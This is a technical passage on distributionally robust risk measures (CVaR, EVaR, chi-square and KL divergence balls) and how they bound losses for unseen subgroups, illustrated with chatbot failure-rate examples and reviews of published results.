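Ganguly and Křetínský (2026), in *Robust Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty*, checked the two descriptions of EVaR against each other on an example with five outcomes. They solved for the worst distribution in the KL ball directly and also minimised the formula over t, and the results agreed to about 0.0001. They replace the KL ball with a ball based on transport distance because the KL ball gives no weight to outcomes that P rules out. *Convex Risk Measures based on Divergence* (2020) extends Ahmadi-Javid's construction to other f-divergences and proves that the resulting measures are coherent.

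EVaR is easier to compute than CVaR when a loss is the sum of many independent parts. The term log E[e^(t × loss)] can then be computed for each part separately and added up, while CVaR requires the distribution of the total loss.

EVaR can also reflect improvements that leave CVaR unchanged. If the loss on each of the 900 good conversations fell from 0.1 to zero, the CVaR at 5% would stay at 0.70, but EVaR would fall from 0.896 to 0.890. *Entropic Risk-Averse Generalized Momentum Methods* (2022) argues for EVaR partly on the basis of a related property, strong monotonicity, which EVaR has and CVaR lacks. Its results on EVaR also give bounds on CVaR, since CVaR is never larger than EVaR.

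### The larger radius in Hashimoto and colleagues

Hashimoto and colleagues base their fairness proposal on their Proposition 2, which uses a chi-square ball of radius (1/α − 1)² to bound the loss of a group with share α. At α = 5% that radius is 361, compared with 19 in the table of conversions.

The gap comes from one step in their proof. They replace (L − 1)² with (1/α − 1)² in every case and then average. But L can reach 1/α on at most a fraction α of the cases, because it has to average 1. Using that fact gives

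E[(L − 1)²] = E[L²] − 1 ≤ (1/α) E[L] − 1 = 1/α − 1.

When α is below one half, (1/α − 1)² is larger than 1/α − 1, so their bound is valid but looser than necessary. For groups of 5%, it gives a chi-square radius of 361, which contains every subgroup that makes up at least 1/362 of P, or 0.28%. The model must then protect groups about eighteen times smaller than intended. For small α, the smallest group covered is roughly α² of P.

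For the chatbot, the larger ball gives only the trivial bound of 1.0, because it contains the group made up of the 20 worst conversations. That group is 2% of P, so a ball needs a radius of only 49 to contain it. Even at α = 25%, the larger radius raises the bound from 0.43 to 0.64.

The replacement step fails when α is above one half, because (L − 1)² equals 1 wherever L is zero, and (1/α − 1)² is then less than 1. Suppose a group makes up 80% of P and has a loss of 1.0 throughout, while everyone else has zero loss. The proposition's radius is 0.0625 and its bound is 0.90, below the group's actual loss. This does not affect how Hashimoto and colleagues use the result, because they set the radius by the smallest group, and with at least two non-overlapping groups the smallest has a share of at most one half.

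*DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021), which presents a method for training on data with outliers, generalised the proposition to the Cressie–Read family. It kept the larger radius, f_k(1/α), which is the largest value of f_k and not its average, and stated no limit on α. *Contextures* (Zhai, 2025) also kept this radius but restricted the result to α of at most 1/e, about 36.8%, which is enough to make the replacement step valid for every k above 1. Both works show that the worst group's loss is at most the CVaR, which is at most their chi-square risk. CVaR is therefore always at least as tight as the chi-square risk if the only aim is to protect groups above a known size.

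The papers also define the chi-square divergence differently. Hashimoto and colleagues leave out the factor of one half that Duchi and Namkoong put in front of it, while both later works include it. Zhai and colleagues therefore give the radius as ½(1/α − 1)², which is 180.5 at α = 5% and describes the same ball as a radius of 361 without the half.

Hashimoto and colleagues define the ball with one convention but take the constant in their worst-case risk formula from the other, which includes the factor of one half. That constant is √(1 + 2(1/α − 1)²), or 26.9 at α = 5%. Their own definition of the ball gives 19.0, and the smallest sufficient ball gives 4.47. Their bound is still valid because the constant is larger than necessary.

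The opposite mistake removes protection. When the definition includes the factor of one half, the right radius for groups of 5% is 9.5. If a developer copies 9.5 into software whose definition omits that factor, the guarantee holds only for groups of at least 9.5%.

### A bound from the mean and standard deviation

One can also bound subgroup losses without solving any optimisation problem. Write m for the mean loss over P and s for its standard deviation. Since L averages 1,

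E_Q[loss] − m = E[(L − 1)(loss − m)] ≤ √E[(L − 1)²] × s,

by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. For a subgroup of mass at least α, the chi-square divergence is at most (1 − α)/α, so

E_Q[loss] ≤ m + s√((1 − α)/α).

The chatbot has a mean loss of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.163. At α = 5% the square root is 4.36 and the bound is 0.86. This is higher than the 0.80 from the chi-square ball because Cauchy–Schwarz does not require L to be nonnegative, as a density ratio must be. To reach 0.86, the good conversations would need a ratio of −0.34. At α = 10% no ratio is negative, and both methods give 0.64. At α = 2% the formula gives 1.29, which exceeds the maximum possible loss.

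This bound is useful because it requires only the mean and standard deviation of the losses. If an evaluation reports these but no individual losses, a reader can still calculate an upper limit on the average loss of every subgroup of a given size.

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, use the same inequality for a different purpose. They study agents that rewrite their own prompts, code and tools while the underlying language model stays fixed. An update may raise the average reward and still make the agent worse at some kinds of task. If the change in expected reward has mean μ and standard deviation σ across user tasks, every subgroup with a share of at least w gains at least

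μ − σ√((1 − w)/w).

Every such subgroup therefore improves if σ is below μ√(w/(1 − w)). This is a demanding test, since an update that adds 0.02 to the average reward would need a standard deviation below 0.0046 to guarantee an improvement for every subgroup of 5%.

The test can also reject updates that make no task worse. Suppose an update adds 0.04 on half the tasks and changes nothing on the rest. Its mean and standard deviation are both 0.02, and the formula allows for a subgroup of 5% that loses 0.067. But the average change over the worst 5% of tasks is zero. The two results differ because unusually large gains increase the variance just as losses do, while a tail average depends only on the worst outcomes.

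Cai and colleagues offer a CVaR condition for tasks on which the agent previously succeeded. Their main rule limits the average absolute change in expected reward on those tasks. If that average is at most 0.02, the average could still be 0.02/0.05 = 0.4 in a subgroup containing 5% of the tasks. Requiring the CVaR of the absolute change at 5% to be at most 0.02 would limit the average in every such subgroup to 0.02.

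### Reasons for using a larger ball

CVaR gives the tightest bound for subgroups of mass α, so a larger ball needs some other justification. One is that it can make training easier. With CVaR at 5%, only about three cases in a batch of 64 influence the model's next update. When losses tie at the threshold, several subgroups can also be equally bad, and each can push the model in a different direction.

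Duchi and Namkoong point out that, for finite k, the worst-case weights are unique unless all the losses are equal, so the worst-case risk has a well-defined gradient, namely the average of the individual gradients under those weights. Uniqueness also requires a ball too small to allow all the weight to fall on several cases tied for the largest loss. The weights change gradually as the losses change, without the jump that occurs when a case enters or leaves the worst 5%.

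Hashimoto and colleagues chose the chi-square ball partly because it was easy to optimise and partly because it outperformed other f-divergence balls in their trials. Their procedure fixes η, trains the model to minimise the average of (loss − η)₊², and then searches over η. Any η gives a valid bound, so a poor choice only makes the bound looser. For the chatbot at 5%, η = 0.5 gives a bound of 0.82, while the best η gives 0.80.

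A ball can also cover changes in use that a subgroup bound handles badly. Suppose a news event raises one kind of question from 0.1% of conversations to 5%, while the others keep their relative proportions. The density ratio for those questions is 50, so the new distribution is not a subgroup of mass 5%, or of any mass above 2%. CVaR covers this change only if α is lowered to 2%, where the chatbot's bound is 1.0.

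But 95% of the new conversations come from the old mixture, and the divergences are small, at 2.40 for chi-square and 0.148 for KL. A chi-square ball of radius 2.5 covers the change and gives a bound of 0.41, while a KL ball of radius 0.15 covers it and gives a bound of 0.27. If every one of the newly popular questions had a loss of 1.0, the true average would be 0.19. The KL ball gave the looser bound for subgroups of a fixed mass, but it gives the tighter one here because a very large density ratio on a few cases raises KL less than it raises chi-square.

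### What a chosen radius means

Duchi and Namkoong remark that connecting subgroup size precisely with the radius of a general ball is "challenging". The conversions above give the subgroup sizes that a ball is guaranteed to contain, and they show how misleading a radius alone can be. In one simulation, where the rare cases made up 5% of the data, Duchi and Namkoong tried radii from 0.001 to 4.5 and several values of k. At the largest radius, the ball contains all subgroups of at least 5.2% for k = 1.5, 10% for k = 2 and 26% for k = 4. At the smallest radius, the guarantee for k = 2 covers only subgroups of at least 99.8%.

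Even after conversion, the worst-case risk over a ball can differ from the loss of the worst subgroup of the corresponding size. For the chatbot, the chi-square bound at α = 5% equals the CVaR at 3.3%, and the KL bound equals the CVaR at about 2.5%. These equivalents depend on the losses, so they would be different for another system and would shift during training.

The radius that reproduces the CVaR exactly differs from system to system, and finding it requires knowing the losses. For the chatbot at 5%, a chi-square radius of 11.5 gives the CVaR of 0.70. For a system with a loss of 1.0 in 5% of cases and zero elsewhere, the same radius gives a bound of 0.79, although those cases form a subgroup with an average loss of 1.0. The smallest radius that is safe for every system at 5% is 19.

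The conversions also don't determine which divergence to use. Duchi and Namkoong leave open how best to choose f and ρ, but they suggest two practical methods. One sorts the training data into five groups by the value to be predicted, holds out part of each group, and picks the settings with the lowest loss on the worst held-out group. The other tunes the settings on a small extra dataset from a population on which the model is known to perform badly. Both can find settings that work well on the groups used for tuning, but the formal guarantee still covers only distributions inside the chosen ball.

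## What does the guarantee add when each case is a pass or a failure?

Many safety tests record only whether each case passed or failed. Give every pass a loss of 0 and every failure a loss of 1, and write p for the overall failure rate. If failures make up at least a fraction α of cases, the worst subgroup of mass α consists of failures alone, and its failure rate is 100%. If they make up less than α, the worst subgroup contains all of them plus enough passes to reach the required size, and its failure rate is p/α. Hence

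CVaR_α = min(1, p/α).

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, call the consequences of this formula very pessimistic. The guarantee for unknown subgroups adds no information beyond the average, since anyone who knows p can compute it with one division.

Suppose a chatbot fails in 1 of every 10,000 conversations. The bound on the failure rate is then 1% for subgroups that make up 1% of conversations, 10% for subgroups of 0.1%, and 100% for subgroups of 0.01%. To guarantee a failure rate of at most 1% in every subgroup that makes up 0.1% of conversations, the overall rate can be at most 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000. Showing a rate that low takes a great many tests.

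At higher error rates, the bound is often 100%, which rules nothing out. The speech recogniser in the opening example got 5.75% of words wrong overall. If each word is a case, the bound for groups that make up 3% of the words is 100%, although the accent group's actual error rate was 30%.

With pass/fail losses, two systems' CVaR curves cannot cross, because the system with the lower failure rate p has the lower bound at every α, except where both bounds are 100%. The certificate α\* is p divided by the acceptable failure rate, so for the chatbot that fails once in 10,000 conversations, α\* is 1% if the acceptable rate is 1%.

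### Every divergence ball has the same problem

A different divergence changes the size of the bound but still makes it a function of p. Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences*, give a short proof. Take any distribution Q in an f-divergence ball of radius ρ, and let q be the failure rate under Q. Now even out the density ratio, so that all failures share one value and all passes share another, without changing q. Because f is convex, evening out cannot raise the divergence, so the new distribution is still in the ball. Its density ratio is q/p on failures and (1 − q)/(1 − p) on passes. The worst-case failure rate is therefore the largest q for which

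p f(q/p) + (1 − p) f((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ ρ,

and nothing about the system enters this condition except p.

For the chi-square ball the solution is p + √(ρp(1 − p)), up to a maximum of 1. With the radius that covers all subgroups of mass α, this is roughly √(p/α) when p is small, where CVaR gives p/α. For a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 the bounds are:

| Smallest mass covered | CVaR | Chi-square | KL | Total variation |
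|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 57% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 32% | 80% | 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

To guarantee a failure rate of at most 1% in groups that make up 0.1% of cases, a developer using the chi-square ball would need an overall failure rate of about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times lower than CVaR requires.

Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) found the same reduction for prediction sets in *Robust Validation*. A prediction set is a set of possible answers that should include the right one with a chosen target probability. To meet that target under every distribution in a ball, the method only needs to aim for a higher probability under P. How much higher depends on f, ρ and the target, but not on the data.

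The general reason is that a single number, p, determines the whole distribution of a pass/fail loss, so any measure that needs no group labels must be a function of p. Holland (2024), in *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control*, calls this "criterion collapse" and shows that it also affects quantiles and several other measures.

### What this means for training classifiers

People usually judge a classifier by its error rate, which is its average 0–1 loss. The 0–1 loss has no slope for a training algorithm to follow, so developers train the classifier on a smoother substitute, called a *surrogate loss*. A common choice is the logistic loss, which is small when the model is confidently right and grows steadily as the model becomes more confidently wrong. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved three theorems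 about DRO with f-divergence balls, one for the 0–1 loss and two for training on surrogates.

Theorem 1 assumes the 0–1 loss. Worst-case risk then ranks models in the same order as their ordinary error rate, except that all models with a worst-case risk of 1 are tied. No model therefore has a lower worst-case risk than the one that is most accurate on average. A developer who chooses training settings by their worst-case error rate will choose the most accurate ones.

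The theorem does not apply to graded losses, and it does not imply that the most accurate model treats every real group well. Even where the theorem applies, Aigner-Horev and colleagues show that ERM can need far more data to reach a given worst-case error rate than to reach the same ordinary error rate.

**Theorem 2** concerns surrogate losses. It assumes that f is differentiable, that the developer knows the true distribution, and that the model can be any function of the input. The surrogate must treat the classes symmetrically and be *classification-calibrated*, meaning that minimising its average yields the Bayes classifier, which predicts the most probable label for every input. Under these assumptions, DRO also yields the Bayes classifier, at least on the inputs to which the worst-case distribution gives any weight.

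The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the DRO model predicts a less probable label for some input. This can be optimal only if the opponent has given that label extra weight. But the model's loss is higher on the more probable label, which it gets wrong, so the opponent could raise the expected loss by moving some weight back to that label. By convexity, the move does not increase the divergence. The original weights were therefore not the worst case.

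A model that can treat every input separately does not have to trade off errors between groups that the input identifies, because the Bayes classifier already gives each group its lowest possible error rate. Real models use one limited set of parameters for everyone, and Theorem 2 does not cover them. It also does not cover CVaR, because CVaR's f is not differentiable.

Holland gives an example of what can happen with a restricted choice of models. In one version of it, model A is right on 90% of cases and confidently wrong on the other 10%, while model B makes the opposite prediction every time. Their logistic losses are:

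| | Loss on the 90% | Loss on the 10% | Average loss | CVaR at 10% | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.13 | 4.02 | 0.52 | 4.02 | 10% |
| Model B | 2.13 | 0.02 | 1.92 | 2.13 | 90% |

ERM picks model A. Minimising either CVaR at 10% or the worst-case risk over the chi-square ball for that mass picks model B. Robust training does change the classifier here, but model B is wrong nine times as often as model A and still fails one group completely.

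**Theorem 3** holds even with limited models and finite data. It assumes a differentiable loss and a model with a single numerical output, such as a two-class classifier. Wherever DRO can settle because the slope of its objective is zero, ERM with a *steeper* loss could settle too. The slope of the steeper loss is the slope of the original loss multiplied by the weight the opponent gives to the case, which never falls as the loss rises. For the chi-square ball, the steeper loss is proportional to (loss − η)₊², which Hashimoto and colleagues minimise once they have fixed η.

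Under a mild condition, the steeper version of a standard surrogate is also classification-calibrated. Hu and colleagues conclude that DRO still optimizes accuracy on the training distribution but becomes more sensitive to outliers. In their experiments with linear models, DRO over a KL ball made more errors than ERM on all eight datasets. By Theorem 1, its worst-case error rate could not have been lower than ERM's either.

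Theorem 3 does not show that DRO and ordinary ERM find the same model. The steeper loss depends on the solution, so nobody could write it down before training, and limited models trained on different losses can treat groups very differently. In one of Hashimoto and colleagues' simulations, users left in proportion to the errors they suffered, and each new linear classifier was trained on those who remained. With ERM, the minority's accuracy dropped quickly after about 300 rounds in most runs, while accuracy held at about 80% with DRO on the logistic loss.

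The theorem also means something different for regression, where developers often judge a model by the same loss they train on. A steeper loss can then make the model more robust by the measure they judge it by, although outliers remain a danger.

### Is the bound close to the truth?

Hashimoto and colleagues respond to Hu and colleagues that the bound remains valid for pass/fail losses, even when it is loose.

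A simple version of their median-estimation problem shows why they expect a tight bound when losses vary little within each group. A system has to choose one number for everyone. The majority, 90% of users, want −1, the minority want +1, and each user's loss is the distance from the number they want. Choosing −1 gives the lowest average loss, 0.2, but the minority's loss is 2. The CVaR at 10%, which can be calculated without group labels, is also 2, so the bound is exact. Minimising CVaR changes the choice to 0, which gives everyone a loss of 1.

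For the chatbot that fails once in 10,000 conversations, the bound can be far from the truth. If its failures are spread evenly, every recognisable group has a failure rate of 0.01%, but the CVaR bound for groups that make up 1% of conversations is 1%. If all the failures fall on one dialect group of that size, the group's failure rate is 1%. The bound is the same in both situations, so a developer can't use it to tell them apart.

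The dialect case also shows that Hashimoto and colleagues' condition is stricter than the CVaR bound requires. Outcomes within the dialect group vary, with 99% of conversations passing and 1% failing, but the CVaR bound is still exact because the group contains every failure. Their chi-square bound is much looser here. With the radius of (1/α − 1)² from their Proposition 2, it allows a failure rate of up to 99%.

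### Grading the failures

A case scored as a pass can still involve serious harm. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades the harm done by tool-using AI agents by severity level. A filter on the agent's tools cut the rate of successful attacks to zero, but one episode, 2% of the total, still reached level 4. Without a defence, 62% of one model's episodes reached level 4 or higher, while the pass/fail score counted only 48% as successful attacks.

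A graded loss adds information because it uses several failure rates instead of one. In the earlier chatbot example, every conversation had a loss of at least 0.1, 10% had at least 0.5, and 2% had 1.0. Wherever one sets the pass mark, the same 5% of conversations can serve as the worst 5%. The CVaR is therefore a sum of pass/fail bounds, each multiplied by the step from one loss level to the next:

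0.1 × 1 + 0.4 × min(1, 10%/5%) + 0.5 × min(1, 2%/5%) = 0.70.

The failure rates in this sum are facts about the system, but someone has to choose the steps. Suppose system A causes serious harm in 5% of cases and none in the rest, while system B causes minor harm in 4% and severe harm in 1%. The choice of scores decides which has the lower CVaR at 5%:

| Scores for minor, serious and severe harm | System A | System B |
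|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 1, 2, 10 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 0, 1, 1 (fail if serious or worse) | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 0, 0, 1 (fail only if severe) | 0 | 0.2 |

All four scales put the harms in an acceptable order, but they differ on whether one severe harm counts as worse than several serious ones. That is a question of values, which testing can't settle. The choice among such scales can change which system looks worse, unless one system has no more cases than the other at or above each severity level. In that case, its CVaR is no higher on any scale that keeps the order. If an evaluation publishes the failure rate at each level, readers can check for this or apply their own scores.

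The choice of scale also matters in practice. In *SHARP*, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) had three language models grade the answers of 11 models to 901 socially sensitive prompts, and combined the grades into a harm score h between 0 and 1. The CVaR of h at 5% was between 0.96 and 1.00 for ten of the 11 models. They preferred to report −log(1 − h), on which the same ten models ranged from 3.5 to 8.4. On this scale, the step from 0.99 to 0.999 in h counts as much as the step from 0 to 0.9.

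Changing the scale reverses the order of two models. Qwen3-235B has the lower tail average on the original scale (0.967 against 0.971), but Gemini 2.5 Pro has the lower one on the logarithmic scale (3.87 against 3.90). These gaps are tiny, and Abhishek and colleagues warn that their data often cannot separate neighbouring models. A larger problem is that they regard only the order of the scores as meaningful, whereas a tail average also depends on the distances between scores.

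Using each case's probability of failure avoids the need for a severity scale. Zhai and colleagues describe five classifiers, each 90% accurate, with at most one wrong on any case. Each one alone has a CVaR of 100% at α = 10%. If the system picks one at random for each case, the average error rate is still 10%, but no case has more than a 20% chance of failure, and the CVaR of those chances is 20%. This bound applies to groups formed without knowledge of the random picks. A group of the cases that actually failed would still have a failure rate of 100%.

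A chatbot that samples its answers is random in a similar way. A tester can run each prompt many times and use the share of failures as that prompt's loss.

### Limiting the shifts to known categories

Hu and colleagues attribute the collapse partly to the opponent's freedom to reweight every case separately. Their remedy is to sort the cases into categories and let the opponent change only how common each category is. Cases within a category keep their relative proportions, so the opponent can no longer pick out the failures. For a chi-square ball whose radius is not too large, the worst-case failure rate becomes

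p + √ρ × (standard deviation of the categories' failure rates),

where the standard deviation weights each category by its share of P.

Suppose the chatbot that fails once in 10,000 conversations handles 100 topics, each making up 1% of conversations. If its failures are spread evenly over the topics, the standard deviation of the topics' failure rates is zero and the worst case is 0.01%. If they all occur in one topic, a radius of 99 gives a worst case of 1%, which is that topic's actual rate. The unrestricted ball of the same radius gives a worst case of about 10% either way.

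Hu and colleagues used class labels as categories for all eight datasets, and also finer subcategories for four of them. Training with the restricted opponent lowered the worst-case error rate in 11 of the 12 comparisons with ERM, but often raised the average error rate substantially. On a letter-recognition task with subcategories, the worst-case error rate fell from 52% to 43%, while the average error rate rose from 18% to 34%.

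The user has to supply the categories. Hu and colleagues suggest class labels, subcategories, or the time and place of data collection. If all the chatbot's failures fell on speakers of one dialect, and those speakers were spread evenly over the 100 topics, every topic would have a failure rate of 0.01% and the method would miss the affected group. A less demanding approach averages the losses of cases that share attributes such as age or region, so the user doesn't have to decide in advance which combinations of attributes form a group.

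## Can chance errors be told apart from a badly served group?

Suppose an erratic chatbot and a patchy chatbot each fail in 1% of conversations. The erratic one has a 1% chance of failing in any given context, whatever the user or topic. The patchy one always fails in 1% of contexts and never fails in the others. With pass/fail losses, ordinary CVaR depends only on the overall failure rate, so at α = 1% it is 100% for both, even though only the patchy chatbot has a group of users it always fails.

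An analyst can tell the two apart by recording each case's *core attributes*, Z, which are the features that may define subgroups, such as a user's age and region or the text of a prompt. The *conditional risk*, μ(Z), is the expected loss for cases with the same core attributes. If Z is the context, the erratic chatbot's conditional risk is 1% in every context, while the patchy chatbot's is 100% in 1% of contexts and zero in the rest. The CVaR of μ(Z) at α = 1% is therefore 1% for the erratic chatbot and 100% for the patchy one.

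The CVaR of μ(Z) is still a worst case over subgroups, but over fewer of them. As with Hu and colleagues' categories, a subgroup can change only how common each context is, so its density ratio L depends only on Z. This gives

E_Q[loss] = E[L(Z) × loss] = E[L(Z) × μ(Z)].

The earlier proof that CVaR is the loss of the worst subgroup then applies unchanged, with μ(Z) in place of the loss.

### Why the conditional version is never larger

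Jensen's inequality states that a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function. For any threshold η, the function (x − η)₊ is convex, so within each context

(μ(Z) − η)₊ ≤ E[(loss − η)₊ | Z].

Averaging over contexts, dividing by α and adding η gives

η + E[(μ(Z) − η)₊]/α ≤ η + E[(loss − η)₊]/α.

This holds for every η, so it also holds when we minimize each side over η. The CVaR of the conditional risk is never larger than the ordinary CVaR. The two are equal when Z determines the loss, as it does for the patchy chatbot.

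*Treatment Effect Risk* (Kallus, 2022) proves the same inequality for a policy's effects on individuals. Nobody can observe one person's outcome both with and without a policy, so researchers can estimate only average effects among similar people, which can hide harm to some of them. Even so, Kallus found that a hypothetical change to job-search counselling in France would help slightly on average but harm a substantial part of the population.

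Kallus also bounded the gap between the two versions. Restated for losses, the bound is

CVaR_α(loss) − CVaR_α(μ(Z)) ≤ E[standard deviation of the loss given Z]/(2α).

In the earlier example of 1,000 conversations divided by age and region, two of the four combinations have an average loss of 0.20 and two have 0.10. With both attributes in Z, the conditional CVaR at 25% is 0.20 and the ordinary CVaR is 0.30, a gap of 0.10. The formula allows a gap of up to 0.22. More simply, if no loss exceeds the average of its context by more than b, the gap is at most b. For the erratic chatbot, b is 0.99, which equals the gap at α = 1%.

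### Measuring conditional risk by repetition

A tester can observe the loss on a case but not μ(Z), which is an expectation. If a context can be repeated, the tester can run it several times and average the losses to estimate μ(Z). Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020) proved in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* that with n contexts and m repetitions of each, the error in the resulting CVaR shrinks in proportion to 1/√m or 1/√n, whichever is larger, so adding contexts cannot make up for too few repetitions.

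Suppose a tester runs the erratic chatbot ten times in each of very many contexts. By chance, about 9% of contexts show one failure and 0.4% show two or more. The worst 1% of contexts have an average observed failure rate of about 14%, although the true rate is 1% everywhere. With 1,000 runs per context, this average falls to about 1.9%. With one run per context, it is 100%, the same as the ordinary CVaR.

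Repetition takes many samples when failures are rare. If a prompt leads to a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, 500 answers will contain 0.05 harmful ones on average. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) instead uses answers sampled from an unsafe model, which produces harmful ones more often. Each answer is weighted by its probability under the tested model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. This method can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. It estimates the conditional risk of one prompt, so Z here is the prompt itself.

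Abhishek and colleagues report a CVaR over prompts. It is a CVaR of conditional risk only if each prompt's score is an average over many answers. With one answer per prompt, it also includes chance errors.

### Training a model when no case repeats

Many inputs occur only once. A patient's full medical record, for example, has only one outcome, which can't show whether a bad prediction was due to chance. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong address this by assuming that similar inputs have similar conditional risks.

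Here the core attributes are the model's inputs, X. The earlier definition of a subgroup of mass at least α applies only to the distribution of inputs, and the distribution of the label given the input is assumed to be the same in every subgroup. This assumption is reasonable when human annotators produce the label by looking at the input. If only some inputs matter, such as location, those can be the core attributes and the rest can be treated as part of the label.

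One of their examples fits a line through the origin to data with 85% of points on the right and 15% on the left. The points on the right follow a line of slope 1 with a lot of noise, and those on the left follow a line of slope −1 exactly. A model with slope 1 has an average absolute error of 0.80 on the right and 1.0 on the left. Its ordinary CVaR at 15% is about 1.89, but three quarters of the cases included in that average are noisy points on the right. The CVaR of its conditional risk is 1.16, much closer to the left group's average error of 1.0. Training on ordinary CVaR would therefore mostly respond to noise in the majority.

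The smoothness assumption is that the conditional risks of two inputs differ by at most a constant times the distance between the inputs. The training method uses it through a convex program. In the version that Duchi and colleagues use for most of their experiments, and leaving out a small technical floor, the program chooses the model, η and nonnegative numbers B_ij to minimise

η + (1/α) × [√(average over i of (loss_i − s_i − η)₊²) + (κ/n²) × Σ_ij distance_ij × B_ij],

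where s_i is the average over j of B_ij − B_ji.

B_ij is the amount of loss that the program moves from case i to case j, with a penalty proportional to the distance between them. A high loss among low-loss neighbours can be spread out with little penalty, so it has little effect on training. Spreading out a cluster of high losses incurs a large penalty because the loss has to move a long way. The constant κ scales the penalty. At κ = 0 there is no penalty, and the method reduces to ERM. As κ grows, the losses stay where they are, and the method becomes ordinary robust training.

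Because of the squares, this is an upper bound on the CVaR of conditional risk. The bound is fairly loose because it uses a factor of 1/α where 1/√α would be enough. A model trained with α = 30% therefore gives some protection to subgroups as small as 9%.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of features d grows. The gap between the trained model and the best achievable value of the bound shrinks like n^(−1/(d+1)), so with ten features, halving the gap takes about 2,000 times as much data. An estimated upper limit on the worst-case risk converges faster, at n^(−1/4), so halving its error takes 16 times as much data. In simulations, the method did better than these rates suggest. With up to ten features, it clearly beat ERM and ordinary robust training from about 500 cases, and with 50 features it beat both with more than 1,000 cases.

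Duchi and colleagues also tried the method on three real datasets:

- **Lexical similarity.** Thirteen people rated how similar the words in each pair were, on a scale from 0 to 10, and the models learned from 1,989 individual ratings. All the models had low average error. On the worst 5% of word pairs, ERM did little better than random guessing, ordinary robust training cut the error by nearly half, and the new method cut it further.
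- **Wine quality.** The models learned to predict quality scores from 1,500 red wines and then scored white wines. The new method had lower error than both alternatives on white wines as a whole and on the worst subgroups of every size tested, for values of κ from 0.1 to 300. White wines are not a subgroup of red wines, so the guarantee did not cover this test.
- **Recidivism.** The models predicted whether people convicted of crimes would reoffend. For each of seven attributes, Duchi and colleagues compared people with and without it and recorded the higher of the two error rates, averaged over 100 random splits of the data.

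The recidivism results were mixed:

| Attribute | ERM error | Change with ordinary CVaR | Change with the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 37.7% | +5.8 points | −1.1 points |
| Young | 44.6% | +1.2 | +0.4 |
| Black | 37.7% | +5.2 | −1.4 |
| Hispanic | 37.5% | +7.4 | −2.1 |
| Other race | 37.9% | +6.6 | −2.6 |
| Female | 37.5% | +5.9 | −1.9 |
| Misdemeanor | 37.6% | +5.1 | −1.8 |

Training on ordinary CVaR made all of these error rates worse. The new method improved six of them, mostly by one to three points, but it did not improve the highest rate. Duchi and colleagues write that the largest improvement, 3%, came in the comparison of young and old, but their table does not support this.

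The program has a variable for every pair of cases, which would mean about 5.9 billion variables for the 76,863 training images in one of the datasets below. Li and colleagues add that training on conditional risk does not work well for deep networks, because they can fit their training data almost perfectly, leaving little loss to learn from. They therefore evaluate the finished model instead of changing how it is trained.

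### Evaluating a finished model

The evaluation needs data that was not used to train the model, with the loss and the core attributes recorded for each case. The steps are as follows.

1. Divide the data into K parts and set one aside.
2. On the other parts, train a second model, μ̂, to predict the loss from Z. Any machine-learning method will do. Find the threshold above which the worst fraction α of its predictions lie.
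3. On the part set aside, compute the CVaR of the predictions μ̂(Z).
4. In the same part, flag the cases whose predicted loss is above the threshold. Add up their actual losses minus their predicted losses, and divide by α times the number of cases in the part. Add the result to the CVaR from step 3.
5. Repeat with each part set aside in turn, and average the K results.

Step 4 is the correction term. Suppose μ̂ has fit some of the noise in the erratic chatbot's failures and predicts a 14% failure rate for the worst 1% of contexts. On fresh data, the chatbot fails 1% of the time in those contexts, as it does in all the others. The correction is 1% − 14% = −13 points, which brings the estimate down to the correct value of 1%.

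When the flagged cases make up exactly a fraction α, the corrected estimate is their actual average loss. They are a subgroup of mass α, so on average the estimate cannot exceed the true worst case. But it can be much lower, so a poor μ̂ tends to make a system look safer than it is. For example, if μ̂ ranked the patchy chatbot's contexts at random, it would flag a random 1% of them, and the estimate would be about 1% instead of 100%.

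For large samples, Li and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of the estimate plus or minus 1.96 σ̂/√n, where the procedure also supplies σ̂. The interval is valid even if μ̂ converges more slowly than the estimate, as long as the largest error in μ̂ shrinks faster than n^(−1/3). The conditional risk must also vary continuously near the threshold, so the interval does not apply to the erratic chatbot, whose risk is the same in every context.

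Their bounds for finite samples assume losses between 0 and some maximum. Errors in μ̂ can shift the result by at most 2/α times their average size, so at α = 5% an average error of 0.01 can shift it by up to 0.4. One version of the bound grows with the complexity of the models from which μ̂ is chosen, so it is of little use for deep networks. Another replaces complexity with the prediction error of μ̂ on fresh data, but its sampling term shrinks only at the rate n^(−1/4). Both also include a term for the error that would remain in the best available μ̂ even with unlimited data.

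The same procedure estimates α\*, the smallest subgroup size at which the worst-case loss is still acceptable. Li and colleagues compute it without the correction term because the uncorrected CVaR never rises as α grows, so a simple search can find where it crosses the acceptable level. The estimate therefore keeps the error that the correction would remove. They guarantee that α\* is either close to the estimate, in relative terms, or below a floor chosen in advance.

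Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, proposed an estimator similar to that of Li and colleagues. Both groups took the correction term from *Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations* (2020), which deals with treatment effects. Subbaswamy and colleagues estimate the threshold η on the training parts and insert it into the CVaR formula, while Li and colleagues minimise over η on the part set aside. Li and colleagues argue that Subbaswamy and colleagues' method lacks a necessary correction for errors in η and that the proof is wrong.

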